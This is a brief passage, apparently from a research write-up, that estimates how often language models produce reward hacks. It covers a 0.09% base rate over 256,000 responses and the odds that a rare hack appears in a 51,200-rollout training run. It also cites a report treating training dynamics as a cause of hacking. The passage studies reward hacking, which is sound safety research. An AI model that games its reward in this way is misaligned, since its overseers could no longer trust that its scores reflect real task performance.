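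Direct sampling is usually enough to estimate the ceiling. The 256,000 base-model responses would contain about 230 hacks at a rate of 0.09%, and a hack with a rate of 1 in 100,000 adds at most 0.3 percentage points to a ceiling at k = 256. A training run with 51,200 rollouts still has a 40% chance of producing such a rare hack at least once. Whether the hack then spreads also depends on the training dynamics, which Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) treats as a cause of hacking alongside loosely specified rewards.
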